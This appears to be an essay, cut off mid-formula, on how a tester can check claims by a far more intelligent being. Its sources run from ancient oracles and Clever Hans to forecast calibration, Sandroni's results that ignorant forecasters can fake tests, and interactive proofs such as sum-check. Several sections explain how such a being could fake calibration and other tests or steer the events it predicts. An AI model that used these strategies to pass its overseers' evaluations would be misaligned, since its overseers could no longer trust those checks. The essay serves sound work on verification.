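Lucian tested Alexander by leaking false information about his questions. He submitted two scrolls under different names, each asking where Homer came from. When Alexander's people asked the servant who brought one of them what he wanted, he said a cure for a pain in the side. They heard that the other scroll asked whether to travel to Italy by land or sea. As Lucian tells it, the first answer recommended an ointment and the second advised going by land. On another scroll he asked one question but wrote on the outside that there were eight, paid for eight, and received eight answers.

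Unlike extra coin tosses, this method can distinguish a being with its own access to the scroll from one that relies on gossip, which will answer the question in the gossip instead of the one in the scroll. The tester can let slip a false sequence of tosses in front of anyone she suspects of helping the being and see which sequence it gives. If it gives the true one, she has ruled out only the people she misled as its source.

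Sometimes the tester unknowingly gives away the answer. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his foot, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was apparently sincere. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. When Pfungst asked him to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. The questioners did not know they were signalling, and spectators who had not been told what to look for never noticed. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes a further test in which Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number to the horse, so that neither knew the sum, and Hans got only 3 of 31 sums right.

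A very intelligent being might read much fainter signs from the tester than a horse can, so the tester should not know the answer while the being replies. She can have a machine toss the coin and lock the result in a box, which she opens afterwards. A pass then also shows that the being knew more about the sequence than she did when it replied.

Even so, the being may only be fast. Many early Christian writers accepted that pagan oracles were sometimes right but denied that a god was behind them, so they had reason to consider this possibility. In *The Apology*, Tertullian attributes the answer about the tortoise to a demon, a spirit that can fly anywhere in an instant: "in a moment he had been to Lydia". On this account, Croesus's test ruled out human runners but not anything faster. Augustine, in *On the Divination of Demons* (2020 translation), adds that demons have sharper senses than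 people and much longer experience. He compares them to a hound that finds a hidden animal by smell. The hound can detect something the hunter can't, but nobody concludes that it is wiser than he is, let alone that it knows everything.

In the 1940s the Cambridge psychologist Robert Thouless designed a test of whether he could communicate after his death, and it shows how easily inference can pass a test of access. The *Los Angeles Times* article *UMGTN CMGVP TLGE RVGB* (a headline in cipher) explains that if he left a sealed message, sceptics could say that someone had shown it to the medium. The package could also be opened only once to check an answer. So he published messages in cipher and kept the keys in his head. Anyone could try as many keys as they liked, and only the right one would produce sensible English.

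But the ciphertext contained enough information to find the key. Codebreakers solved one of Thouless's three ciphers in 1948 and another in 1996, according to ScienceBlogs' *Richard Bean solves another top 50 crypto mystery* (2019). In *Data scientist cracks unsolved cipher*, Bean (2019) describes how he solved the last one. He suspected that the key came from a book, and over a few days had a computer try some 37,000 of them until Francis Thompson's poem *The Hound of Heaven* produced readable text. A medium who announced that key might have learned it from Thouless or found it with a computer. If the tester instead locks away the results of 20 coin tosses and publishes nothing about them, the being has nothing to decipher.

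If she has excluded all of these routes and the being still names the sequence, it had access to those 20 tosses, but she hasn't learned whether it knows what is in the next drawer. She can learn a little more by preparing a thousand locked boxes, each with its own sequence, and testing the being on 60 picked at random. A being that knows the contents of only 95 per cent of the boxes will get all 60 right less than 5 per cent of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the being knows nearly all of the thousand, though it isn't evidence about anything outside her boxes.

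### Sealed predictions

The tester can avoid leaks more thoroughly by asking about something that hasn't happened yet, because there is no answer to leak. But she must record the prediction where the being can't change it. Alexander once encouraged a Roman commander, Severianus, to invade Armenia and promised him victory. After Severianus and his army were destroyed, Lucian says, Alexander replaced the prophecy in his records with one that advised against the invasion.

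The prediction should also stay secret until the event, in case it affects what people do. A cryptographic hash function can meet both requirements. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same string. A forecaster can publish the string now and the file later. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (November 2007), Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the result, and published the hash of their prediction. The blog post *2008 election correctly predicted* (2007) explains that they had in fact made 12 documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They wanted to show that MD5, a hash function then in wide use, was no longer safe.

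Newer hash functions resist this attack as far as anyone knows. But their security depends on how hard it is to find two files with the same hash, and a being much more intelligent than the tester might be able to find them. She would be wiser to have the being write its prediction on paper and give the paper to somebody she trusts.

She also needs to know how many predictions there were. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the right forecast and splits them the same way. He continues this way, and after ten weeks one person has seen ten right forecasts in a row. To that person, the chance of this happening by luck seems to be 1 in 1,024, but someone was certain to receive ten right forecasts.

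She could ask for ten more forecasts. If she is the only person left, he will get them all right with probability 1/1,024. But he may have started with 1,048,576 people, which is enough to give one of them 20 correct forecasts in a row. For 33 rounds, he would need more people than are alive. A tester doesn't need to worry about this trick if she has questioned only one being, about events that she chose, and kept all its answers. Someone who consults a being because of its famous successes should worry, even if nobody meant to deceive her, because if a thousand oracles guess, people will hear most about the few that were lucky.

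### What no one could calculate

A correct prediction may also come from inference. In the *Life of St. Antony* (excerpt, 2003), demons see heavy rain in Ethiopia and run ahead to Egypt to announce that the Nile will flood. Antony remarks that a person who could run as fast could have done the same. Augustine makes a similar point about doctors, sailors and farmers, whose forecasts can look like divination to people who don't know their trade. A tester may likewise choose an event that she can't predict but others can, such as an eclipse if she knows no astronomy.

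The finite agent needs an event that no reasoner could predict from any measurements it could make. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no physical intelligence could do this, however good at reasoning, because it would have to start from approximate measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the prediction is useless.

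Heninger's example, which he worked out for the research group AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces among three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has radius $R$, and there is a gap of $L$ between them. Suppose the ball's real path is a small distance $db_0$ to one side of the predicted path. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle. If $\theta$ is the angle at which it strikes, the difference $d\theta$ satisfies $db_0 = R\cos\theta\,d\theta$. The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other, and by the next disc they are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart. The new error is therefore

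$$db_1 \ge \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

With $R$ = 2 cm and $L$ = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, it is $5^{12}$ times as large after 12 bounces, which is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disc might miss it. A being that could measure a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents it from predicting many more than that, because the more exactly it fixes the ball's position, the less certain the ball's velocity becomes.

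If a being correctly wrote down in advance, game after game, where the ball would be after 20 bounces, it could not have worked this out from measurements. Weather is a more convenient test. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. The tester has to ask for specific predictions, such as the rainfall in her street on a named day next year, because chaos often leaves averages predictable, and anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January.

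This limit would not apply to an omniscient being, which would not need to measure anything. But even an omniscient being might fail the test, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics nothing in the present settles where the ball will go. If there is no truth about it yet, there is nothing for the being to know. A right answer is therefore stronger evidence for unusual access than a wrong answer is against it.

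Critics of the argument from chaos point out that people plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems, so chaos can't be much of an obstacle to a greater intelligence. In pinball, for example, skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that will return it to them. AI Impacts notes that this keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the board. Chaos limits how well players can predict the ball's path among the discs, but they can win without predicting it.

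A being that can interfere with the ball escapes the limit in another way. If it predicts 12 bounces from the launch, its initial error grows by a factor of 244 million. If it can watch the ball and nudge it after each bounce, perhaps with a magnet under the board, it has to correct only one bounce's growth at a time. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) concedes the same about the weather, which people might partly control by seeding clouds if they adjusted the seeding every day. So a being could announce where the ball will be after 20 bounces and then steer it there.

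### Foretelling what one will do

Augustine thought that demons very often predict things they are about to do themselves, as when they foretell a sickness and then spoil the air to cause it. Tertullian accused them of making people ill, prescribing a strange remedy and then ceasing to do harm, so that the remedy seems to work. Predicting an event takes no special insight if the predictor can cause it.

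A being's prediction comes true with probability 1 if the being knows what will happen, and also if it can make the event happen. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1, however improbable the event. Keeping the prediction secret helps to distinguish them when the being can act only through people who hear it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank. Secrecy doesn't help when the being predicts where a ball will land and can steer it with a magnet. The being may still need to see where the ball is in order to steer it, but this is knowledge of the present.

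Augustine also thought that demons' predictions fail when a higher power upsets their plans. This suggests that the tester should ask about events that somebody else controls or that are beyond the being's reach, though she may not know how far that reach extends. Events that have already happened are safer because the being can't change them, but somebody may have told it about them.

Light from a distant galaxy nearly avoids both problems. The tester could point a telescope at a galaxy a billion light years away and ask whether each of the next 20 particles of light to arrive will be redder or bluer than a certain shade. The light set out a billion years ago, so the being is too late to affect its source, and no signal from the source could have overtaken it. If the tester picks the shade so that redder and bluer are equally likely, a guesser will get all 20 right about once in a million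 attempts. The being could still tamper with the telescope.

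## Forecasts that an ignorant forecaster can fake

A being asked whether it will rain next Tuesday may answer with a probability, say 70 per cent, instead of yes or no. This need not be an evasion, because there may be no truth yet about Tuesday's weather beyond the chance of rain. The tester then has to judge whether the being knows the true chances or has made them up.

A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on Tuesday also gives a 30 per cent chance of a dry day, so neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, point out that nobody can prove such a forecaster wrong tomorrow, only over time. Rain on Tuesday would favour a forecast of 70 per cent over one of 60 per cent, but with a likelihood ratio of only 7/6.

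### Calibration

The usual test is to collect many forecasts and group them by the probability announced. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of x per cent happen x per cent of the time. Suppose the being announces a probability of rain each day for ten days, saying 80 per cent on five days and 20 per cent on the other five. If it rains on four of the 80 per cent days and one of the 20 per cent days, the being is calibrated.

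To measure how far a forecaster falls short, let $n(p)$ be the number of days, out of $n$, with forecast $p$, and $\bar a(p)$ the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

$$K=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{n}\,\bigl(\bar a(p)-p\bigr)^2,$$

and a calibrated forecaster scores 0. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. It equals the calibration score plus a refinement score, which is high when the forecaster gives the same number to wet days and dry ones. For all three, lower is better. Here are four ways of forecasting the same ten days, five of them wet:

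| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five days (four wet), 20% on five (one wet) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% on wet days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If it rains on half the days, someone who forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as someone who foresees the weather perfectly. Foster and Hart (2023) give a six-day example in which another forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but more useful to someone planning a picnic than the one who always says 50 per cent.

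Calibration tests catch careless forecasters. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who predicted political and economic events between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 per cent probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that came true 12 per cent of the time. These pundits were presumably trying to predict events correctly, and a being that only wants to pass the test can do much better on it.

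### Calibrated on any weather

Olszewski and Sandroni give a simple example of how to fake a test in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008). The tester compares the average forecast chance of rain with the share of days on which it rained, and fails the being if the two are far apart after many days. A being that knows nothing can pass by forecasting 50 per cent on the first day, then 100 per cent whenever its average forecast has been too low and 0 per cent whenever it has been too high.

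In practice this means predicting that tomorrow will be like today. If the being gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on the first day and it rains, its forecasts total half a wet day too few, so it forecasts 100 per cent for the second day. If the second day is also wet, the total stays half a day too low, and if it is dry, the total becomes half a day too high. The gap never grows, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of wet days. If wet and dry days alternate, the being passes despite being wrong every day after the first.

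This trick would fail the calibration test, because it would never have rained on the days when the being said 100 per cent. Any fixed rule can fail the test, because an opponent who controls the weather and knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. The forecasts then miss by at least 50 percentage points on average.

But the opponent can do this only if he knows today's forecast before he chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can be almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by picking forecasts partly at random. This holds even if the opponent remembers every earlier forecast, as long as he can't predict the forecaster's next random choice.

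The mathematician Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995 and wrote it out in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022). He first supposes that the forecaster knows the opponent's plan, which may itself involve chance. She can then easily be calibrated by working out the probability of rain under the plan each day and announcing it to the nearest 10 per cent. When she says 70 per cent, the true chance is between 65 and 75 per cent. Over enough such days, luck should move the share of wet days by no more than another 5 points, so the share should be between 60 and 80 per cent.

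She doesn't know the plan, so Hart uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games. Suppose both players have finitely many options and may randomise among them. If, for each plan the opponent might adopt, the forecaster has a reply that does well against it, then she also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against every plan. Ordinarily this inference would be invalid, just as the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is the mother of all children. Hart's proof also shows that she needs $N^3$ days to get an expected error of at most $1/N$. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point.

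According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper came out in 1998, seven years after Foster and Vohra's technical report.

The tester might respond by looking for patterns. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the being says 50 per cent every day. The being is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checks only those days will catch the being. Foster and Vohra report in their 2011 survey, however, that a suitably randomising forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out, even though there are infinitely many. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration as a way of making the forecaster's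 imagined world hard to tell from the real one.

### Any test that accepts the truth

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass many tests besides calibration. The result covers every test that ends after a fixed number of days, uses only the forecasts and the weather, and gives a forecaster who announces the true chances at least a 95 per cent probability of passing, whatever those chances are. A forecaster who knows such a test but nothing about the weather can also pass it with a probability of at least 95 per cent on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

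In the simplest case, the test lasts one day, and the tester wants a being that knows the true chance of rain to fail no more than 5 per cent of the time. If a being says 50 per cent, she can't fail it when it rains, because a being that truthfully said 50 per cent would then fail half the time. The same is true when it stays dry. So an ignorant being can say 50 per cent and be certain of passing.

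A harsher one-day test shows what randomising adds. The tester passes a forecast above 50 per cent only if it rains, and a forecast of 50 per cent or less only if it stays dry. A being that knows the chance is 90 per cent will pass 90 per cent of the time. Its worst case is a chance of exactly 50 per cent, when it passes half the time. An ignorant being that always gives the same forecast might always fail. Instead it can toss a coin and say either 90 or 10 per cent:

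| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Says 90% | pass | fail |
| Says 10% | fail | pass |

Whatever the weather, it passes with probability 1/2, which is all that the test guaranteed to a being that knew the true chance.

For a longer test, Sandroni treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and a player called Nature, who chooses the weather and may do so at random. A forecaster who announces the true chances each day passes the test with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so she could do this well if she knew how Nature was randomising. A version of the minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that passes with the same probability whatever Nature does.

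Nature gains nothing by choosing the probabilities at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide whether tomorrow's chance of rain will be 90 or 10 per cent. For someone who can't see the coin, the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and the test must accept that as a true description of the day.

The tester learns very little from a pass. A being that knows the true chances passes with probability at most 1, and a skilful faker with probability at least 0.95, so the likelihood ratio in favour of knowledge is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Collecting ten thousand days of weather data instead of ten doesn't raise this limit if she keeps the same 95 per cent guarantee.

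The faker has to know the test. If the tester picks one of several tests at random, a being that knows the odds she uses can treat the whole arrangement as one larger test and fake that. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy fakes all tests at once, so a tester could gain something by keeping both her test and her method of choosing it secret. But a very intelligent being might guess how she was likely to test it.

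### Tests with no time limit

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a tester who relies only on the record so far also gains nothing by leaving the end date open and reserving the right to fail the being at any time. They call such a test future-independent, meaning that if two beings have given the same forecasts up to today, she must fail both or neither. If a being that knows the true chances passes such a test with a probability of at least 95 per cent, an ignorant one can bring its own probability of passing as close to 95 per cent as it likes.

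The result still holds if the being forecasts each day's weather a fixed number of days ahead. In 2008, Eran Shmaya extended it to tests in which the tester need not reach a verdict in finite time. These tests can use practically any rule that one could write down in terms of forecasts and outcomes.

Fines don't screen out an ignorant being. Suppose the tester pays the being a fee for its forecasts but fines it £1,000 if it fails the test. A being that knows the true chances and fails at most 5 per cent of the time has an expected fine of at most £50, so it will accept any fee above £50. An ignorant being can keep its expected fine as close to £50 as it wants, whatever the weather, so it will accept the fee too. A larger fine doesn't help, because the fee would have to rise in proportion for the informed being to still accept.

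### Asking for the whole theory

Olszewski and Sandroni's proof suggests that the tester should also ask about weather that may not happen. For example, the being could tell her today how likely rain is on Thursday if Wednesday is wet, and how likely if Wednesday is dry. To cover 30 days this way, it would have to give a forecast for every possible history of wet and dry days, just over a billion numbers in all, although it might be able to express them in a short formula.

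Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, designed tests for such complete theories. For each theory, they pick out a set of infinite weather sequences to which that theory assigns probability 1 and almost all other theories, in a technical sense of "almost all", assign probability 0. For example, a being that claims every day has an independent 30 per cent chance of rain passes if the share of wet days settles at 30 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent, the being has probability 0 of passing.

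An ignorant being could still pass some of these tests by picking its theory at random. Dekel and Feinberg found a test that can't be passed this way, but they had to assume the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), by Olszewski and Sandroni, gives such a test without that assumption.

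This protection has serious drawbacks. The tester can fail a being after finitely many days if she accepts a small risk of failing one that knows the truth, but she can never pass any being. Foster and Vohra warn that she may have to wait an extremely long time before she fails a fraud. A fraud will also survive on many weather sequences, since Dekel and Feinberg guarantee only that it fails on some infinite collection of them. And a being could have an honest reason to decline the test. It might know each day's chance of rain only on the evening before, or there might be no truth about how likely rain would have been after weather that never happened.

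### Limiting the possible chances

Sandroni's result applies to a tester who rules out nothing about the chances beforehand. If she can rule out some possibilities, she may be able to detect an ignorant forecaster. In the one-day test above, suppose she knows that the chance of rain is either 90 or 10 per cent. A being that knows which of the two is correct will pass 90 per cent of the time, but an ignorant one still can't guarantee more than 50 per cent. The minimax argument fails because choosing between the two chances by coin toss produces a 50 per cent chance of rain, which she has ruled out.

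A restriction on the possible chances helps expose an ignorant forecaster only if it rules out some mixtures of the chances it allows. Olszewski and Sandroni show that knowing the chance always lies between 30 and 70 per cent doesn't help, because any mixture of chances in that range is also in the range. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, studied how to write a contract that an informed expert will accept and an ignorant one will refuse. Their solution also relies on a restriction that rules out some mixtures.

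With the weather, the tester would need a reason to rule out a chance of 50 per cent, and if she is wrong she will reject a being that tells the truth. She would be safer setting the chances herself. Each day she could toss a coin in private to decide whether to fill an urn with 90 black balls and 10 white or the reverse, then draw one ball after the being has given its forecast. The being passes if the colour it called more likely comes up on at least 15 of 20 days. A being that knows what is in the urn passes about 99 per cent of the time, and an ignorant one about 2 per cent of the time, whatever strategy it uses. But a pass would show only that the being has access to her urns, much as if it had named the cards in her drawer.

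Other economists have looked for milder restrictions. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider only theories from which a forecaster could learn enough, in time, to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. The being must name the date by which it will have learned enough, and the tester checks the predictions it makes then. An ignorant being can't fake its way through this test. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, found a test for cases in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The test requires endless data, and they note that a fraud can still succeed when the data are finite.

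### Comparing two forecasters

A tester who rejects one being must still decide whether to take an umbrella, so she must rely on another forecaster or her own judgement. For this reason, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, argue that she should compare forecasters instead of testing one in isolation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true chances, a tester who knows nothing about them can use a simple test to identify that forecaster within a fixed time, as reliably as she likes.

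The test amounts to comparing likelihoods. Suppose one forecaster says 70 per cent every day and the other says 50 per cent. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the ratio is

$$1.4^{70}\times 0.6^{30}\approx 3{,}700.$$

An ignorant being can no longer pass by averaging the possible chances when it is compared with an informed rival. If a coin toss sets the chance of rain at either 90 or 10 per cent, 50 per cent is a fair forecast for anyone who can't see the coin, but a rival who can see it will do better. This is how Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the reversal of Sandroni's result.

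The tester still has to find a rival that knows the true chances, and if she had one, she could ask it for them. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, two ignorant forecasters working independently can each fake forecasts that pass a test meant to identify one who knows the chances. The survey also notes that a forecaster who knows both the method of comparison and how its rival makes forecasts can fake its own, just as one who knows the test can. A being that can predict what the local weather service will say tomorrow may therefore be able to pass a comparison with it without knowing the true chances.

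If the being's Brier score is consistently better than the weather service's on days whose weather it could not have influenced, she can at least conclude that it is the better forecaster of that weather. She doesn't learn how close its forecasts are to the true chances, because the best possible score depends on how unpredictable the weather is. A score of 0.25 is poor for sunrises, but it is the best that anyone who knows only the chances can expect for tosses of a fair coin.

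### What it takes to fake a test

A proof that a faking strategy exists doesn't give the being a practical way to find it. In a ten-day test with eleven allowed forecasts (0, 10, 20 per cent and so on), a forecasting rule must give a forecast for each of 1,023 possible weather histories, so there are $11^{1023}$ rules, a number with more than a thousand digits. Mathematicians have found quick methods for faking calibration without searching through all these rules. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) asked whether some tests can't be faked by any quick method.

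One of their tests uses the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code, with 1 for wet and 0 for dry. If the sequence spells out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 97 and 89, she checks what probability the being gave to those factors after the number had appeared. She fails the being if that probability was below 5 per cent and passes it in every other case.

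A being that knows the true chances will seldom fail, because it fails only when the factors that appear had less than a 5 per cent chance of appearing. An ignorant being can be sure of passing on every sequence only if it gives at least a 5 per cent chance to the right factors of any number that comes up. Anyone could then use it to factor numbers by drawing possible continuations at random from its forecasts, about 20 on average, and multiplying to see which are right. Nobody knows a way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two very large primes in a reasonable time, and many codes depend on this.

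Fortnow and Vohra also built a harder test from interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. To fake this test, an ignorant forecaster would have to solve any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Some of these problems are thought to be much harder than factoring. For any limit on a forecaster's computing power, they also describe a test that no forecaster within the limit can fake, though running the test takes somewhat more power than the limit allows.

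They conclude that Sandroni's result probably has little relevance to practical forecasting methods. That is reassuring about weather services and stock-market pundits, whose computers can't do the computations needed to fake such a test, but much less so about a being the tester suspects of enormous intelligence. To fake the factoring test, the being needs no information about the weather, only the ability to factor a number it has already seen. A very intelligent being might excel at this, so it may be able to pass the test while knowing nothing of the true chances.

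In their survey, Foster and Vohra recommend scepticism when a forecaster passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated than the test. The tester usually faces such a forecaster. She can only make her test as hard as her own computing ability allows, and she doesn't know how much the being can compute.

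## Proofs that a weak verifier can check

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, retells a story he learned from Steven Rudich. A man claims to be God and, when a crowd asks for proof, offers to beat anyone at chess. He beats Garry Kasparov, but the onlookers don't see why being good at chess makes him God. He then claims that it is mathematically impossible to beat him when he plays White, and invites them to try every possible sequence of moves as Black. Someone objects that there are more sequences than atoms in the universe, so they could lose to him every day for a century and still not know whether some untried sequence would win.

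Aaronson argues that the objector is wrong, because the crowd can ask the man a short series of random questions, each following up his last answer, and become as confident as it likes that he knows a winning strategy for White. If he is lying, the crowd will almost certainly catch him. The method dates from the end of 1989 and relies on a fact about polynomials that has little to do with chess.

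### Answers that are easy to check

The crowd faces the checking dilemma because nobody there can work out the right answer. But some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the tester asks which two whole numbers, both larger than 1, multiply to give 1,022,117. By hand, she might have to try dividing by all 168 primes below 1,000 before she reached 1,009, which works. If the being replies "1,009 and 1,013", she can check the answer with one multiplication.

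*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as other examples. Computer scientists call a method quick if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as $n^2$, and slow if it grows exponentially, like $2^n$. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP were the same, the tester could quickly find any answer she could quickly check, and would need the being much less.

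Other claims don't come with an answer to check. László Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, illustrates this with King Arthur and his magician Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent but whom nobody trusts. Arthur wants to marry his 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. He begins to show Arthur every possible way to pair them off, with a mismatched couple marked in each, but there are 150! of these (150 × 149 × 148 and so on), too many for Arthur to check. Merlin then finds 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Arthur can check this, and it proves that at least one of those knights can't be matched with a lady he likes.

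Next Arthur asks for a seating plan for the Round Table in which no knight sits beside someone he would fight. Again no such plan exists, but Merlin can't find a short proof of this, and Arthur condemns him to eternity in a cave. A good seating plan would be easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works whenever there is no such plan. The bearded man's claim is difficult for a similar reason, since it concerns every reply Black could make.

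### Questions chosen at random

A commenter on Aaronson's post suggests a simpler case, in which someone convinces a colour-blind person that two colours differ. Suppose the tester is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The being says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the being whether she did. If the balls differ in colour, it can always tell. If they are identical in every way, it can only guess, and its chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. So if it keeps answering correctly, she can become confident that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

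Computer scientists use the same idea to compare networks of points joined by lines. Two networks have the same shape if one can be turned into the other just by relabelling its points. With 10,000 points, the tester can't try every relabelling, so she picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the being which one she started from. If the networks have different shapes, a being with enough computing power can always answer. If they have the same shape, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent being will be wrong half the time.

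In an interactive proof, a weak verifier who can toss coins checks a claim made by a powerful prover she doesn't trust. Here the tester is the verifier and the being is the prover. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* lists two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier will catch the prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and does its best to trick her.

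The usual definition allows a large risk of error. In Babai's version, an honest prover with a true claim must convince the verifier at least two thirds of the time, and a prover with a false claim can succeed at most one third of the time. The verifier can make the risk as small as she likes by repeating the exchange and going with the majority.

A proof in this sense differs from what cryptographers call an argument. An argument may allow convincing "proofs" of false statements, so long as finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power (Thaler 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Arguments are good enough for checking the work of an ordinary computer, but they are a bad choice for a tester who is trying to find out how much computing power the being has.

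### The sum-check protocol

The method behind the chess fable is called the sum-check protocol, and a small example shows how it works. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers start again from 0 when they reach 101, as hours do on a clock. So 119 counts as 18. The tester and the being both know the polynomial

$$g(x,y)=2x+xy+3.$$

The being claims that the four values of $g$ with $x$ and $y$ each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 17. The tester could check this directly by working out the values, which are 3, 3, 5 and 6, and adding them. But suppose she is willing to work out only one value of $g$ herself.

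1. She asks the being to add up over $y$ only and leave $x$ as an unknown, $X$. It sends $5X+6$. She puts in 0 and 1, gets 6 and 11, and sees that they add up to 17, as claimed.
2. She still doesn't know that $5X+6$ is the right polynomial. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out that $5X+6$ is 56 there. The being must now justify 56.
3. With $x$ fixed at 10, the being sends a polynomial in the other unknown, $23+10Y$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 33, which add up to 56.
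4. She picks a second random number, say 7, and finds that $23+10Y$ is 93 there. She then works out $g(10,7)=20+70+3=93$ for herself. The two agree, so she accepts the claim.

Now suppose the being lies and claims that the total is 18. It can't send $5X+6$, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 17 and the tester would notice immediately. It has to send something false, such as $6X+6$. The exchange might then go like this:

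| | Honest being | Lying being |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 17 | 18 |
| First polynomial | $5X+6$ | $6X+6$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Its value at 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Second polynomial | $23+10Y$ | $23+20Y$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 23 + 33 = 56 | 23 + 43 = 66 |
| Its value at 7 | 93 | 62 |
| The tester's own $g(10,7)$ | 93 | 93 |

The being's lie passes every check except the last. To defend the false total, the being had to send a false polynomial. That polynomial gave a false value at 10, and to defend that value the being had to send another false polynomial. In *PHYS771 Lecture 16*, Aaronson compares the prover to the girl in *Rumpelstiltskin*, who gets trapped in bigger and bigger lies.

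Two different straight lines cross at most once, even modulo 101. The false line $6X+6$ agrees with the true one only at 0. If the tester happened to pick 0 in the first round, the value the being had to defend next would be true, and it could answer honestly from then on. The being has at most a 1 in 101 chance of such luck in each of the two rounds, so a lie survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent, however cleverly the being chooses its polynomials.

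For larger problems, *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the usual bound as

$$\frac{\mu d}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

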